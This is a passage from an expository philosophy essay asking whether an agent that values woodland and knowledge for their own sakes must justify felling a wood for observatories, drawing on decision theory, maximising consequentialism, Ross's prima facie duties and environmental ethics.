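# Must an agent that values many things for their own sake justify destroying them?

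## What the question asks

Whether an agent must justify destroying something it values is a question in moral philosophy and decision theory. It arises for any agent that judges acts by their results and values more than one thing for its own sake, because such an agent can often get more of one thing it values by using up another. Environmental philosophers have argued over the question when discussing forests and species, and other moral philosophers when discussing works of art and old institutions. Writers on artificial intelligence raise it when they consider what a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, would do with the Earth.

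Suppose an agent owns 100 hectares of old woodland. It values the wood for its own sake, and would do so even if nobody ever walked there or sold timber from it. It also values knowledge for its own sake. The wood grows on a hill under dark skies, and the agent could clear some or all of it to build observatories. No law forbids this, and nobody else has a claim to the land. Must the agent justify felling the trees? If so, can it do so by saying that the astronomy was worth more to it?

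### Ends, means and resources

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains value "for its own sake" through a chain of questions about why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is perhaps good because it pleases them. The answers eventually reach something that "just is" good, and its goodness explains the goodness of everything earlier in the chain. Terminal value is the value an agent places on something for its own sake. Instrumental value is the value a thing has only because it helps bring about something else.

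Philosophers more often call terminal value "final" or "noninstrumental". Many call it "intrinsic", but that word is ambiguous. O'Neill (1992), in *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, distinguishes three meanings: that a thing is more than a means, that its value depends only on its non-relational properties, and that its value exists whether or not anyone values it. Terminal value involves only the first. People may value a wilderness for its own sake because no human being has left a mark on it, even though that is a fact about its relation to human beings. Similarly, the agent may value its woodland for its own sake because such woodland is rare.

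The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, builds the distinction into a small model of a decision-maker. The model has four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a function that gives the probability of each outcome under each action. The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over all outcomes O, of the utility of the outcome times its probability given the action:

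EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

The decision-maker takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose it wants a sister to survive pneumonia, and assigns a utility of 1 to her survival and 0 to her death. Penicillin raises her chance of living from 0.3 to 0.9, so giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The utility function records only terminal values, such as the sister's survival. It doesn't include the wish to give penicillin, which comes from the probabilities and would vanish if the decision-maker learned that penicillin made pneumonia worse.

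An agent built this way is a maximiser, meaning that it always takes the option with the highest expected total value by its own measure of value. A consequentialist agent is any agent that judges acts solely by the outcomes it expects from them. This includes maximisers, but also agents that settle for the first good-enough outcome. An agent can choose by outcomes without believing any moral theory, including consequentialism. In the basic version of that theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rightness of an act depends only on whether its consequences are intrinsically better than those of the alternatives.

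Yudkowsky also argues that an agent can sacrifice something it values for its own sake. If saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would withhold the penicillin, and then go off and cry. It would be contrary to common sense to conclude that he had cared about her life only as a means. Similarly, an agent that fells a hectare of oak for an observatory may still have valued the oak for its own sake.

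A thing can have both kinds of value at once. Besides being dear to the agent, the woodland may hold the soil on the hill and keep the stream clean. Baard (2019), in *The Goodness of Means*, argues that whether one means can stand in for another depends partly on how many there are. If countless things serve an end equally well, any of them will do, but if only one thing serves it, an agent has great reason to take care of that thing. A filtration plant could keep the stream clean in the wood's place, but it would not replace the wood's terminal value. Sometimes the two kinds of value are harder to separate. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, discuss Christine Korsgaard's observation that people value handsome china and enamelled frying pans partly for their own sakes, but only if they are useful.

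A resource is anything that can serve several ends but, once used for one, is no longer available for the others. Using it has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use. The hill is a resource because ground under a telescope dome cannot also be under trees. This depends on the agent's ends, so if the agent cared only about the wood, the hill would have no second use and would not be a resource.

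To destroy a thing is to make it stop existing. Felling a stand of oaks destroys the stand even if the timber lasts for centuries in a roof. Declining to plant a new wood destroys nothing, though it might deprive the agent of just as much value.

That difference matters only if it can matter which thing has the value. A bearer of value is the particular thing that is valuable, not the amount of value it has. With money, it doesn't matter which bearer you have. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) illustrates this with an example: you pick up a $10 note that a stranger has dropped, and at the same moment one of your own $10 notes flies out of your pocket and into the stranger's hands. Neither of you has anything to regret. Now suppose the agent fells its woodland and grows an equally fine one on a different hill. The amount of value is the same, but the original bearer is gone.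 Philosophers disagree about whether the agent has something to regret.

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing can have value for its own sake. W. D. Ross, the British moral philosopher, thought that only facts could, so that what is valuable is strictly the fact that the wood exists, not the wood. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that if the wood's existence is valuable, that is because the wood itself is. They add that anyone who prefers facts must still say which fact. Perhaps it is good that the wood exists, or that it continues to exist given that it already does. Perhaps its ceasing to exist would be bad, or bad only if someone wilfully destroyed it. If the wood's ceasing to exist is what is bad, a gale that flattens ten hectares is as bad as a felling crew that clears them, but if the badness lies in wilful destruction, the gale does not count.

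### What "must justify" can mean

In *Justifications and Reasons*, the legal philosopher John Gardner says that an act calls for justification, in the strict sense, only when there is some reason against it. In a looser sense, one can ask "why?" about any act. A partial justification gives some reasons for the act, and a complete one gives reasons strong enough to prevail over those against it.

Felling the woodland easily passes this test, since the agent itself thinks the wood's value counts against felling it. Blowing up a serviceable bridge that nobody loved would also pass, so instrumental value is enough to create a demand for justification. Terminal value changes what can meet that demand. An equally good second bridge removes the objection to destroying the first, but a substitute for the wood's services removes only part of the objection to felling the wood.

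The test does not specify how much the agent has to show, and people who say that the agent "must justify" the felling may be making any of three demands.

On the mildest reading, the agent must count the full value of the woodland it would destroy, and may then choose whichever option has the greatest total value. An agent that treated the wooded hill as vacant building land would violate this requirement. So would an agent that felled the oaks when the bare moor next door would have served equally well, since it evidently ignored the oaks' value.

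On the default reading, which is more demanding, there is always a reason against destroying the wood, though other reasons can outweigh it (philosophers call this a "pro tanto reason"). The agent keeps the wood unless it has a better reason to fell it. The environmental philosopher Warwick Fox (1993) defends a view of this kind in *What Does the Recognition of Intrinsic Value Entail?*, where he argues that recognising intrinsic value reverses the onus of justification. While people regard a forest as merely useful, whoever objects to felling it has to show that it is more useful standing, but once they recognise its intrinsic value, whoever wants to fell it has to make the case. Fox compares this to the difference between a court that presumes guilt and one that presumes innocence. He rejects the common but stronger view that whatever has intrinsic value is inviolable, because it would leave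 those who find such value in plants as well as animals with nothing to eat.

Fox has in mind disputes between environmentalists and developers, where much depends on which side must make its case first. An agent deciding alone has no opponent, so the burden of justification only determines what it does when the reasons balance or when it cannot tell which are stronger.

On the premium reading, the gain from destroying something must exceed the loss by a margin, or be of some special kind. Nebel examines several views on which we have reason to preserve a thing even when something of equal or greater value could replace it. If that reason counts in addition to the value lost, the gain must outweigh both, and a gain that only just exceeds the loss will not be enough. Nebel means a pro tanto reason, so the required margin could be large or very small.

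An example with invented figures shows how the three readings differ. Suppose one hectare of the woodland is worth 10 to the agent, and an observatory on that hectare would bring the agent knowledge worth 9, 10 or 11. Everything else is equal, and the premium is 2. An agent that otherwise decides by total value would act as follows.

| | Gain of 9 | Gain of 10 | Gain of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost reading | Keep the hectare | Either | Clear it |
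| Default reading | Keep | Keep | Clear it, with the reason for keeping it outweighed but still in force |
| Premium reading | Keep | Keep | Keep, until the gain passes 12 |

When the gain is 9, the agent should leave the trees alone on every reading, and it needs no special respect for woodland to see this. The cost and default readings differ about what the agent should do only at an exact tie, but they also differ about whether it has any cause for regret after felling the hectare for a gain of 11. Gardner insists that a defeated reason is not cancelled, so someone who rightly acts against a reason may still have cause for bitter regret. A defender of the default reading can say the same about felling the hectare. On the cost reading, the agent has already subtracted the hectare's value from the gain and has nothing further to answer for.

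The version of the premium reading that requires a special kind of gain does not fit the table. If only saving lives could justify felling the wood, an observatory could not justify it whether it was worth 11 or 1,000 to the agent, but a fever hospital on the same plot might.

### Failing by one's own values and wronging someone

"Must" can also express a demand of rationality or a demand of morality. An agent meets the demand of rationality by acting in line with its own values. If it fells a hectare of woodland it values at 10 to build an observatory it values at 9, it has failed by its own standards, even if nobody else is worse off. The demand of morality concerns whether the agent wrongs someone or something, such as the animals that live in the wood, the people who love it, or conceivably the wood itself. An agent that didn't care about woodland could clear the whole hill without being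 irrational and might still do wrong.

A moral demand also does not follow simply because a living thing has a good of its own. O'Neill's example is a gardener who knows what makes greenfly flourish and can consistently think that she ought to harm them. He thinks natural things have value independent of human valuations, but that this value does not by itself oblige anyone to do anything. A defender of nature still has to show how it creates an obligation, and O'Neill thinks the most promising argument is that caring for other living things for their own sake is part of a flourishing human life.

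Moral philosophers also disagree about whether a justified act can still be wrong. In *In Defence of Defences*, Gardner (2002) describes the "closure view", which he finds in both Kant and the utilitarians. On this view, an act is wrong only if it is wrong after counting every reason for and against it, so "justified wrongdoing" is a contradiction in terms. Gardner thinks this is a serious mistake. He holds that an act can be both wrong and justified, and that the person who did it may then owe regret, an apology or repair, and at the very least owes an account of why he did it. The closure view fits the cost reading, since once the sum favours the observatory there is no wrong left to explain. Gardner's own view is closer to the default reading, and it turns the burden into a duty to answer for what one has done. Because a stand of oaks cannot accept an apology, that duty is easier to make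 sense of when the agent has harmed people.

Three answers to the woodland question have serious defenders. The first is that a higher total value is enough to justify felling, so the number of hectares to fell can be calculated. The second is that the wood's value is always a reason against felling it, which the agent must meet with a better reason. The third, held by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, is that even a somewhat better replacement may not be enough. Defenders of these answers disagree about whether a maximiser can consistently favour what already exists, and whether usefulness for other ends is the right sort of reason to set against a terminal value. They also disagree about cases where the felling cannot be undone, and where woodland and astronomy have no common measure, contrary to the assumption behind the figures 9, 10 and 11. All these difficulties also arise in the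 dispute about a superintelligence with many goals, where the Earth takes the place of the hill.

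## The view that a higher total is justification enough

A maximiser answers the woodland question by comparing totals. When it calculates the value of building an observatory, it subtracts the value of the oaks it would have to cut down. If the total is still higher than under any other plan, that is justification enough, and asking for a further reason would count the oaks twice.

On this view, an agent needs as much justification for keeping a thing as for destroying it. Keeping the wood means giving up the telescopes that could be built on the same land, so if the agent has to explain the loss of the oaks, it equally has to explain the loss of the astronomy.

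An agent that needs a stronger reason to fell a wood than to keep it will sometimes end up with less of what it values. Suppose again that a hectare of wood is worth 10 and an observatory on it 11, and that the agent will fell the wood only for a gain of at least 2. If it is offered this exchange on ten separate hectares, it refuses each time and forgoes 10 units of value in total. By its own measure, that is as bad as losing one of the hectares to fire. A defender of the margin may reply that the figures omit something, such as the value of this particular wood's continuing to exist. The maximiser can add that value to the sum, but the agent should then still choose the highest total.

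As a moral doctrine, this is maximising consequentialism. Vallentyne (2006), in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism*, defines it as the view that an act is permissible if and only if no alternative has more valuable consequences. This definition leaves open what is valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. One can therefore hold that only acts with the best consequences are permissible while denying that pleasure is the only good, as G. E. Moore did by also counting beauty and knowledge. David Cummiskey, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), notes that a pluralist can count even ecosystems as good in themselves. But he also reports the standard complaint that consequentialists rule out no act on principle alone. A consequentialist who values old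 woodland for its own sake would still fell the last of it if the result were good enough.

### From many values to one utility function

All this assumes that woodland and astronomy can go into the same sum. The usual argument for that assumption is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They began with preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. They proved that if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, one can give each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the conditions as follows:

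- Completeness: of any two options, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third option.

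The utilities come from the agent's preferences among lotteries. Suppose the agent ranks a quarried hill lowest, a wooded hill higher, and a wooded hill with one observatory highest, and that the lowest outcome has a utility of 0 and the highest a utility of 1. If the agent is indifferent between the plain wooded hill for certain and a lottery with a 0.75 chance of the highest outcome and a 0.25 chance of the quarry, the plain wooded hill has a utility of 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but once they are chosen, the agent's preferences determine the utility of every other outcome.

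Completeness requires the agent to rank woods and telescopes against each other, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires it. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Its standard defence is the "money pump" argument. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, then B for C, then pay to trade C for A, which leaves it with what it had at the start and less money.

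Continuity does the most to make the wood tradeable. An agent that gives the wood absolute priority would refuse any risk to the trees, however small, for any gain in knowledge. This violates continuity, because no lottery between losing the wood and keeping it with a little more knowledge would be exactly as good to the agent as keeping the wood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defends the condition by observing that people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 will still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Likewise, an owner who says that no knowledge is worth any risk to the wood, but lets astronomers camp there in a dry August, has accepted a small risk of fire for the sake of knowledge.

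Independence makes the agent weigh each outcome strictly by its probability. An agent that satisfied only completeness and transitivity could rank a finite list of outcomes, but the numbers representing that ranking would not measure how much better one outcome was than another.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms don't determine how much a wood is worth. An agent that would give up every telescope on Earth for one oak can satisfy them all. Their theorem also gives no reason to obey the axioms. *A fungibility theorem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that it only describes agents that already do. The essay instead uses a different theorem, which starts from a list of values and on which an agent should maximise the expectation of a weighted sum of them.

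That theorem is easiest to see with two values. Each policy open to the agent is a point on a graph, with expected wood value on one axis and expected knowledge value on the other. Because the agent can choose between policies by drawing lots, the points fill a region without dents. A sensible agent picks a point on the outer edge, where it can get more of one value only by accepting less of the other. A straight line touches the region at that point, and its slope gives a rate of exchange between the two values. The agent therefore acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum. But every point on the edge has its own line, so the theorem does not determine which rate the agent should adopt.

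The economist John Harsanyi proved a related result about groups in 1955. If a group's preferences respect unanimity among its members (the "Pareto conditions"), its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that when a group satisfies slightly weakened versions of these conditions, its utility differs from a weighted sum of its members' utilities by at most half of the parameter that measures the weakening. If the same mathematics is applied to a single agent's values, an agent that slightly violates the conditions would still have something close to a rate of exchange between those values.

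A weighted sum of values differs from a weighted sum of hectares, however. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked out how to build a utility function over several measurable goods, which they call attributes. In *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (1976), Keeney explains two conditions that simplify the task. A pair of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if the agent's trade-offs between the two do not depend on how much it has of the rest. Our agent meets this condition if the amount of astronomy it would accept for a hectare of oak is the same whether the stream below is clean or foul. An attribute is utility independent if the agent's preferences between gambles over that attribute alone do not depend on the levels of the others.

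For two attributes, each utility independent of the other, Keeney's theorem leaves only two forms, which one formula can cover:

u = a·u₁(wood) + b·u₂(knowledge) + c·u₁(wood)·u₂(knowledge)

Here u₁ and u₂ measure the utility of each good separately, and a and b are weights. If c is zero, the function is additive. Otherwise it is multiplicative, and the value of extra woodland depends on how much knowledge the agent has. The additive form is a special case, as the abstract of *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* notes.

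An agent's choice between two lotteries shows which of the two forms its function has. The first lottery gives it an even chance of having both the wood and the knowledge or neither, and the second gives it an even chance of having only the wood or only the knowledge. Each good has the same probability in both lotteries, so an agent with an additive function is indifferent between them. An agent that prefers the first thinks the goods are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

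### How much of the wood survives

Suppose now that the agent must divide its 100 hectares between w hectares of wood and k hectares of observatories. The table gives the totals for two utility functions. The figures are invented, but the pattern depends mainly on the shape of the function.

| Plan | U = w + 2k | U = √w + 2√k |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all 100 hectares | 100 | 10 |
| Keep 50 | 150 | 21.2 |
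| Keep 20 | 180 | 22.4 |
| Keep 1 | 199 | 20.9 |
| Keep none | 200 | 20 |

With U = w + 2k, each hectare is worth 1 under trees and 2 under telescopes, however many of each the agent already has. Replacing a hectare of trees with telescopes therefore always adds 1 to the total, so the agent clears the whole wood, although it values every tree for its own sake. This is a corner solution, a best choice that gives everything to one good. If the weights were reversed, the agent would keep the whole wood and build nothing. Keeney uses a similar contrast to illustrate how preferences differ. One group would give up all the fish in a stream for another 1,000-megawatt power plant, while another group would not give up one per cent of them.

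The second function, U = √w + 2√k, has diminishing returns. Cummiskey explains the idea by noting that an extra $10,000 a year makes a much bigger difference to someone earning $20,000 than to someone earning $100,000. The first hectare of observatories adds 2 units and loses only 0.05 from the woodland, because the agent has so much woodland left. As the clearing goes on, each further hectare adds less and loses more, and the agent should stop when the gain equals the loss. At the margin, a hectare is worth 1/(2√w) as woodland and 1/√k as observatories. These are equal when k = 4w, which means 20 hectares of woodland and 80 of observatories. Felling the last hectare of woodland would lose 1 unit and gain only 0.1.

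The more goods this agent values, the more of its wood it destroys. If it values n goods equally, each needs its own ground on the hill, and U is the sum of the square roots of their areas, the best plan gives each good 100/n hectares. The agent keeps 50 hectares of wood with two goods, 10 with ten, and a tenth of a hectare with a thousand. U equals 10√n, so it rises even as the wood shrinks. An agent that starts with a large stock of one good and values many others therefore has many reasons to break up the stock.

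That result depends on the new goods competing with the trees for land. If a new good depends on the trees, valuing it protects more of the wood. Suppose the agent with the function √w + 2√k comes to care about woodland birds as well, and values them at another √w. Its function is now 2√w + 2√k, and it keeps 50 hectares of the wood instead of 20.

Diminishing returns also do not guarantee that any of the woodland on this hill survives. Suppose the agent has 25 hectares of equally good woodland in the next valley. Its function becomes √(w + 25) + 2√k, and its best plan is to clear the entire hill. The agent cares no less about woodland than before, but it has enough elsewhere that even the last hectare here is worth less to it than one more hectare of telescopes.

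Valuing many things therefore protects some of each kind, but no particular specimen. The term √w doesn't specify which 20 hectares remain. If some stands are finer than others, the agent keeps the finest, and if all are alike, it may as well keep the ones farthest from the road. A hectare is safe only while the agent has no other way to keep that much woodland that would sacrifice less of the other things it values.

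Goods can also protect each other by being complementary, with each making the other more valuable. Perhaps the trees screen the telescopes from stray light, or the agent loves the sight of a dome among oaks. Suppose U = w + 2k + wk/20. Neither good has diminishing returns on its own, and without the last term the agent would clear everything. With it, the agent keeps 40 hectares and builds on 60, for a total of 280, compared with 200 for clearing the hill. Moore went further with his principle of organic unity, which holds that adding up the values of the parts cannot give the value of the whole. The entry on consequentialism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes consequentialists who accept this and compare whole worlds instead of adding. They can still be maximisers, since they require the best world available.

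Sometimes a larger stock makes each hectare more valuable. An unbroken forest may be worth far more than the same area in scattered copses. If U = w²/40 + 2k, the whole wood is worth 250, the whole hill under telescopes 200, and the division that keeps 40 hectares of wood only 160. A maximiser then keeps every hectare, but only because the unbroken wood has the highest total, and a large enough rise in the value of astronomy would reverse the choice.

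### What the maximiser may and may not do

On this view, the agent may destroy a thing if and only if doing so is part of a plan whose expected total is at least as high as that of any other available plan. Destroying it can therefore be unjustified even when that yields a higher total than keeping it. In the square-root case, clearing the whole hill is worth 20 and leaving it alone is worth 10, but the agent isn't justified in clearing it all because sparing 20 hectares would be worth 22.4.

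Wanton destruction is therefore irrational for such an agent. If it burns a stand of oaks and gets nothing in return, it lowers the total it is trying to raise. Preserving something at a net loss is also irrational. If the agent leaves all 100 hectares standing, it gives up more than half the value it could have had.

The agent need not recalculate the total before every decision. Consequentialists usually distinguish the standard that makes an act right from the procedure for deciding what to do. Cummiskey compares the decision procedure to tennis, where a player who stops to work out each shot will lose. If owners who calculate whether to fell an old wood tend to overrate their building projects, a maximiser might do best to follow a rule against felling any old wood. It would then behave much like someone who thinks woods deserve special protection, but it would drop the rule once it had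 good evidence that another would produce a higher total.

Vallentyne attacks the moral version of this view by criticising the main argument for it, which has three premises: an act is permissible only if moral reasons support it best; the value of consequences is always a moral reason; and, apart perhaps from certain prior constraints, it is the only moral reason. It follows that, within those constraints, one must maximise the value of consequences.

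He replies that some moral reasons make an act more desirable without bearing on whether it is permissible. He has such a reason to wrap his wife's birthday present carefully, but he does nothing wrong if he wraps it badly. Perhaps the value of consequences works the same way once they are good enough. Morality would then require only that people "satisfice", or produce enough value. Vallentyne also thinks that a maximising morality leaves people too little freedom. In the woodland case, for example, keeping 21 hectares instead of 20 lowers the total by less than a hundredth of one per cent, yet a strict maximiser must count it as wrong.

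I find this objection stronger against one half of the maximiser's conclusion than against the other.

 

Satisficing would allow an owner to keep the whole wood even if felling it would produce more value, provided the result was good enough. But it would not forbid felling. By Vallentyne's definition, every consequentialist theory, including satisficing ones, implies that if an act is permissible, so is any more valuable alternative. So if keeping the wood is permissible and felling it would produce more value, felling is permissible too. Forbidding it would require a constraint on how people may promote value, and Vallentyne argues separately that morality contains some such constraints.

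### Whether the starting point matters

The claim that keeping and destroying need equal justification rests on the fact that the calculations above depend only on how much woodland and how many observatories the agent ends up with, not on what the hill holds now. Suppose the agent with the function √w + 2√k had inherited 100 hectares of observatories instead of 100 hectares of oak. If it could turn observatories into equally good woodland at no cost, it would pull down 20 hectares of them and end up with the same division as before.

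In practice, converting land loses some value, so the starting point does matter. Suppose each hectare converted loses 0.05 units, in either direction. Starting from a fully wooded hill, the agent now stops felling with about 40 hectares left. Starting from a hill covered in domes, it replants only about 10. If it inherits anything between 10 and 40 hectares of wood, it leaves the hill as it is. It does this because of the loss from conversion, not because it prefers the status quo. The effect protects domes as well as trees, and it disappears if conversion loses nothing.

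In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose detecting an unjustified preference for the status quo by asking anyone who thinks it would be bad to reduce some quantity whether it would also be bad to increase it. The LessWrong entry *reversal test* quotes their reasoning: when a quantity could take many values, few of which are even locally best, it would be surprising if the actual value happened to be one of them. Anyone who thinks it is should therefore give a reason. So a person who objects to felling ten hectares of the wood should say whether they would also object to replacing ten hectares of a neighbour's observatories with trees. If they would, they have to explain why the present division is the right one.

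Bostrom and Ord grant that people can often meet this challenge. Someone could point to the cost of conversion, or show that an old wood and a new plantation are different goods, so that the two changes are not really opposites. The test therefore supports the symmetry claim only as a starting presumption. It places a burden on someone who favours the present state without saying what is good about it.

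### When the agent knows the wood better than the observatory

An agent usually knows more about what it has than about what it would get. The agent has walked through the wood for years, while the observatory is still only a plan. Whether this breaks the symmetry depends on what the agent is uncertain about.

If the agent does not know how much weight astronomy deserves, and the weight on √k is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the expected weight is still 2, so the agent still keeps 20 hectares. Suppose instead that it knows the weight is 2 but not how well the telescopes will work. The sky over the hill is equally likely to be so poor that the telescopes yield nothing or so clear that each hectare yields as much as two. The expected yield is unchanged, but the expected utility of the observatories falls from 2√k to about 1.4√k, because doubling the yield less than doubles the utility. The agent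 now keeps 33 hectares.

Keeney gives an example of the same effect. One policy would certainly kill half the fish in a stream, and another would carry an even chance of killing all of them or none. The expected loss is the same, but Keeney says that most people would prefer the certain loss of half. He reports no survey, though one would expect this preference from anyone to whom losing the last fish matters more than losing the first. For an agent that values w hectares of woodland at √w, the certain survival of 50 hectares is worth 7.1, while an even chance of keeping 100 or none is worth 5.

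This caution can also count against keeping the wood. Suppose the telescopes are reliable, but there is an even chance that a fungus in the soil will soon kill every oak on the hill. If the fungus is harmless, the wood will be twice as rich as expected. The agent then keeps only 11 hectares. It holds less of whichever good is riskier, regardless of which good is already there.

A maximiser is also not allowed to favour the wood simply because it is a sure thing. The French economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that people are tempted to choose this way. In one version of his example, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66 per cent chance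 of $2,400 removed from each, so independence requires the same preference in both cases. An owner breaks the same condition if it gives the wood extra weight for being certain, beyond what the shape of its utility function explains. It could avoid this by counting the regret of losing a sure thing as part of the outcome, but the regret would then be included in the total it maximises.

Unequal knowledge creates a more serious problem when the agent compares many proposals. Suppose the agent knows that one hectare of wood is worth 12. Ten architects propose observatories for the site, each really worth 10, but the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. The probability that at least one estimate is 13 is 1,023 in 1,024. If the agent acts on these estimates, it will almost always fell the wood and lose 2 units each time. If it knows that such designs usually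 turn out to be worth about 10, it should lower the high estimate and keep the wood.

So the agent should demand better evidence of the observatory's value than of the wood's, for a reason that a maximiser can accept. If it had chosen the wood as the most promising of ten descriptions and bought it unseen, it would have to be just as suspicious of the wood's supposed value. If the agent can learn more before deciding whether to fell the wood, it should also count the value of keeping that choice open.

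A maximiser judges its decision by what it could expect at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes and the teenager dies. Some utilitarians say that Alice acted wrongly but without blame, while others judge her by the consequences she could have foreseen. On the second view, an agent that felled 80 hectares for an observatory on good evidence was justified even if the telescope mirrors crack in the first winter, but one that relied on an architect's brochure was not, even if astronomers make great discoveries there.

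## The view that value gives a standing reason against destruction

A maximiser counts the value of the oaks as a loss and subtracts it. Defenders of the default reading object that whatever is valuable for its own sake also gives everyone a standing reason not to destroy it, which still applies when better reasons outweigh it.

The model for such reasons comes from W. D. Ross, whose *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930) attacks the utilitarian assumption that whatever produces the most good is right. Suppose that keeping a promise would do one person 1,000 units of good, and that breaking it would do someone else 1,001. If the assumption were self-evident, it would also be self-evident that the promise should be broken. Ross thinks that only a much bigger difference would justify breaking it.

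Ross said that a promise creates a "prima facie duty", which determines what one should do unless it conflicts with a weightier prima facie duty. Other such duties come from past wrongs, favours received, and the chance to help people or avoid harming them. He apologised for the phrase because it suggests a duty that only seems to exist. He compared these duties to physical forces such as gravity, which still pulls on a body when a stronger force moves it the other way. He gave no general ranking of the duties and thought people must judge in each case which is the weightiest.

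Ross did not apply any of this to woodland. The duty not to harm that he described concerns other people, and the things he counted as good in themselves were virtue, knowledge, pleasure and the matching of pleasure to virtue.

Joseph Raz makes the more general claim in *Value, Respect, and Attachment* (2001). He distinguishes three responses to a valuable thing: recognising its value, preserving it (or at least not destroying it), and engaging with it, such as by reading a novel or walking in a wood. Whether to engage with it is largely a matter of taste, but everyone has reason to do the first two, which Raz calls respect. On this view, someone bored by opera may choose never to attend one but still has a reason not to burn the scores.

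T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), argues that valuing something often doesn't mean trying to bring about more of it. Betraying one friend to make several new ones wouldn't show how much a man valued friendship. Valuing friendship is mainly seeing reasons to be loyal to the friends one has. The example is less decisive for woodland, which can't be hurt by disloyalty as a friend can, but it shows that people can value something without wanting to maximise it.

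### The last man

*The Last Man* (Lamb 2018) examines what Richard Routley's 1973 example of the last man proves. The example gave environmental philosophers a case in which nature's usefulness to people could not explain why destroying it was wrong. In it, the last person to survive the collapse of the world system sets out to kill every living thing he can, perhaps painlessly. Routley used the example against a principle he thought central to Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man meets both conditions, but Routley thought he still acts wrongly and concluded that the principle is false.

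Lamb argues that the example establishes less than it may seem to, since it doesn't require trees to have rights, and Routley's first presentation of it doesn't explicitly commit him to their having intrinsic value. Routley considered repairing the principle by also forbidding acts that would harm other people if they were there, but he wasn't satisfied with this. H. J. McCloskey had already suggested that the last person in the universe could have a duty to preserve a great painting without owing that duty to the painting.

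The last man example also doesn't show whether the value of living things is a standing reason against destroying them or only a loss to be weighed against gains. The last man gains nothing important, so any maximiser that values living things will condemn him for lowering the total. G. E. Moore, a consequentialist, had used a similar case in 1903. He imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see, one of mountains, rivers and sunsets and the other a single heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful one should exist, though he later decided that nothing could be good without some conscious experience.

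Routley's variant, the "last people", is closer to the woodland question. The last people exterminate the wild animals and the fish of the seas, farm all the arable land intensively, and replace the remaining forests with quarries or plantations. They gain something from this destruction, but readers who condemn them may do so only because they think the crops and stone were worth less than the forests. A test of the standing-reason view would have to stipulate that the gain was greater, then ask whether the last people still had anything to justify. Far fewer readers would find the answer obvious.

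### Killing a species

The philosopher Holmes Rolston argued in *Duties to Endangered Species* (1995) that it takes more to justify ending a species than killing the organisms that belong to it. His example is *Rhododendron chapmanii*, an endangered shrub of the south-eastern United States. When one plant dies, another takes its place, and the species needs this turnover to adapt. After the last plant dies, no other can replace it. Rolston calls extinction "a kind of superkilling" because it ends a story of many millennia and leaves it no possible future.

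Rolston (1985), in *Duties to endangered species*, had already said that the wrong is in stopping this historical flow of life. The course notes *Rolston, Duties to Endangered Species (1985)* paraphrase him as concluding that if it makes sense to say that nobody should kill individuals without justification, it makes more sense to say that nobody should superkill a species without "superjustification". The notes also mention his case of people killing hundreds of rabbits on an island to protect a plant once thought extinct.

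In the 1995 article, Rolston writes that humans ought not to destroy values in nature "without overriding justification producing greater value", a condition that a maximiser could accept. He adds that people may override the duty to a species in the case of pests or disease organisms, though the duty still stands. A maximiser can explain much of this need for justification by the size of the loss, just as it can explain why someone who burns down a library needs a better excuse than someone who burns one book.

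One part of his view is harder to explain in that way. He thinks humans have a duty not to cause a species' extinction but no duty to save a species from natural extinction, and he compares the difference to that between murder and death from natural causes. He does point to different results, since new species usually replace those that die out naturally, while human-caused extinction tends to close off future evolution. But suppose a rare orchid in the agent's woodland will die out either because the soil changes naturally or because the agent builds on the site. If the results are the same, and preventing either loss would require the same sacrifice, a maximiser has equal reason to prevent both. The comparison with murder suggests that the agent has a stronger reason not to cause the extinction than to prevent a natural one.

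### What a standing reason adds to a cost

If the reason against felling the oaks were nothing more than their value, this view would be the same as the maximiser's. It might add something on four points: missing evidence, ties, the aftermath of a justified loss, and the kinds of reason that count.

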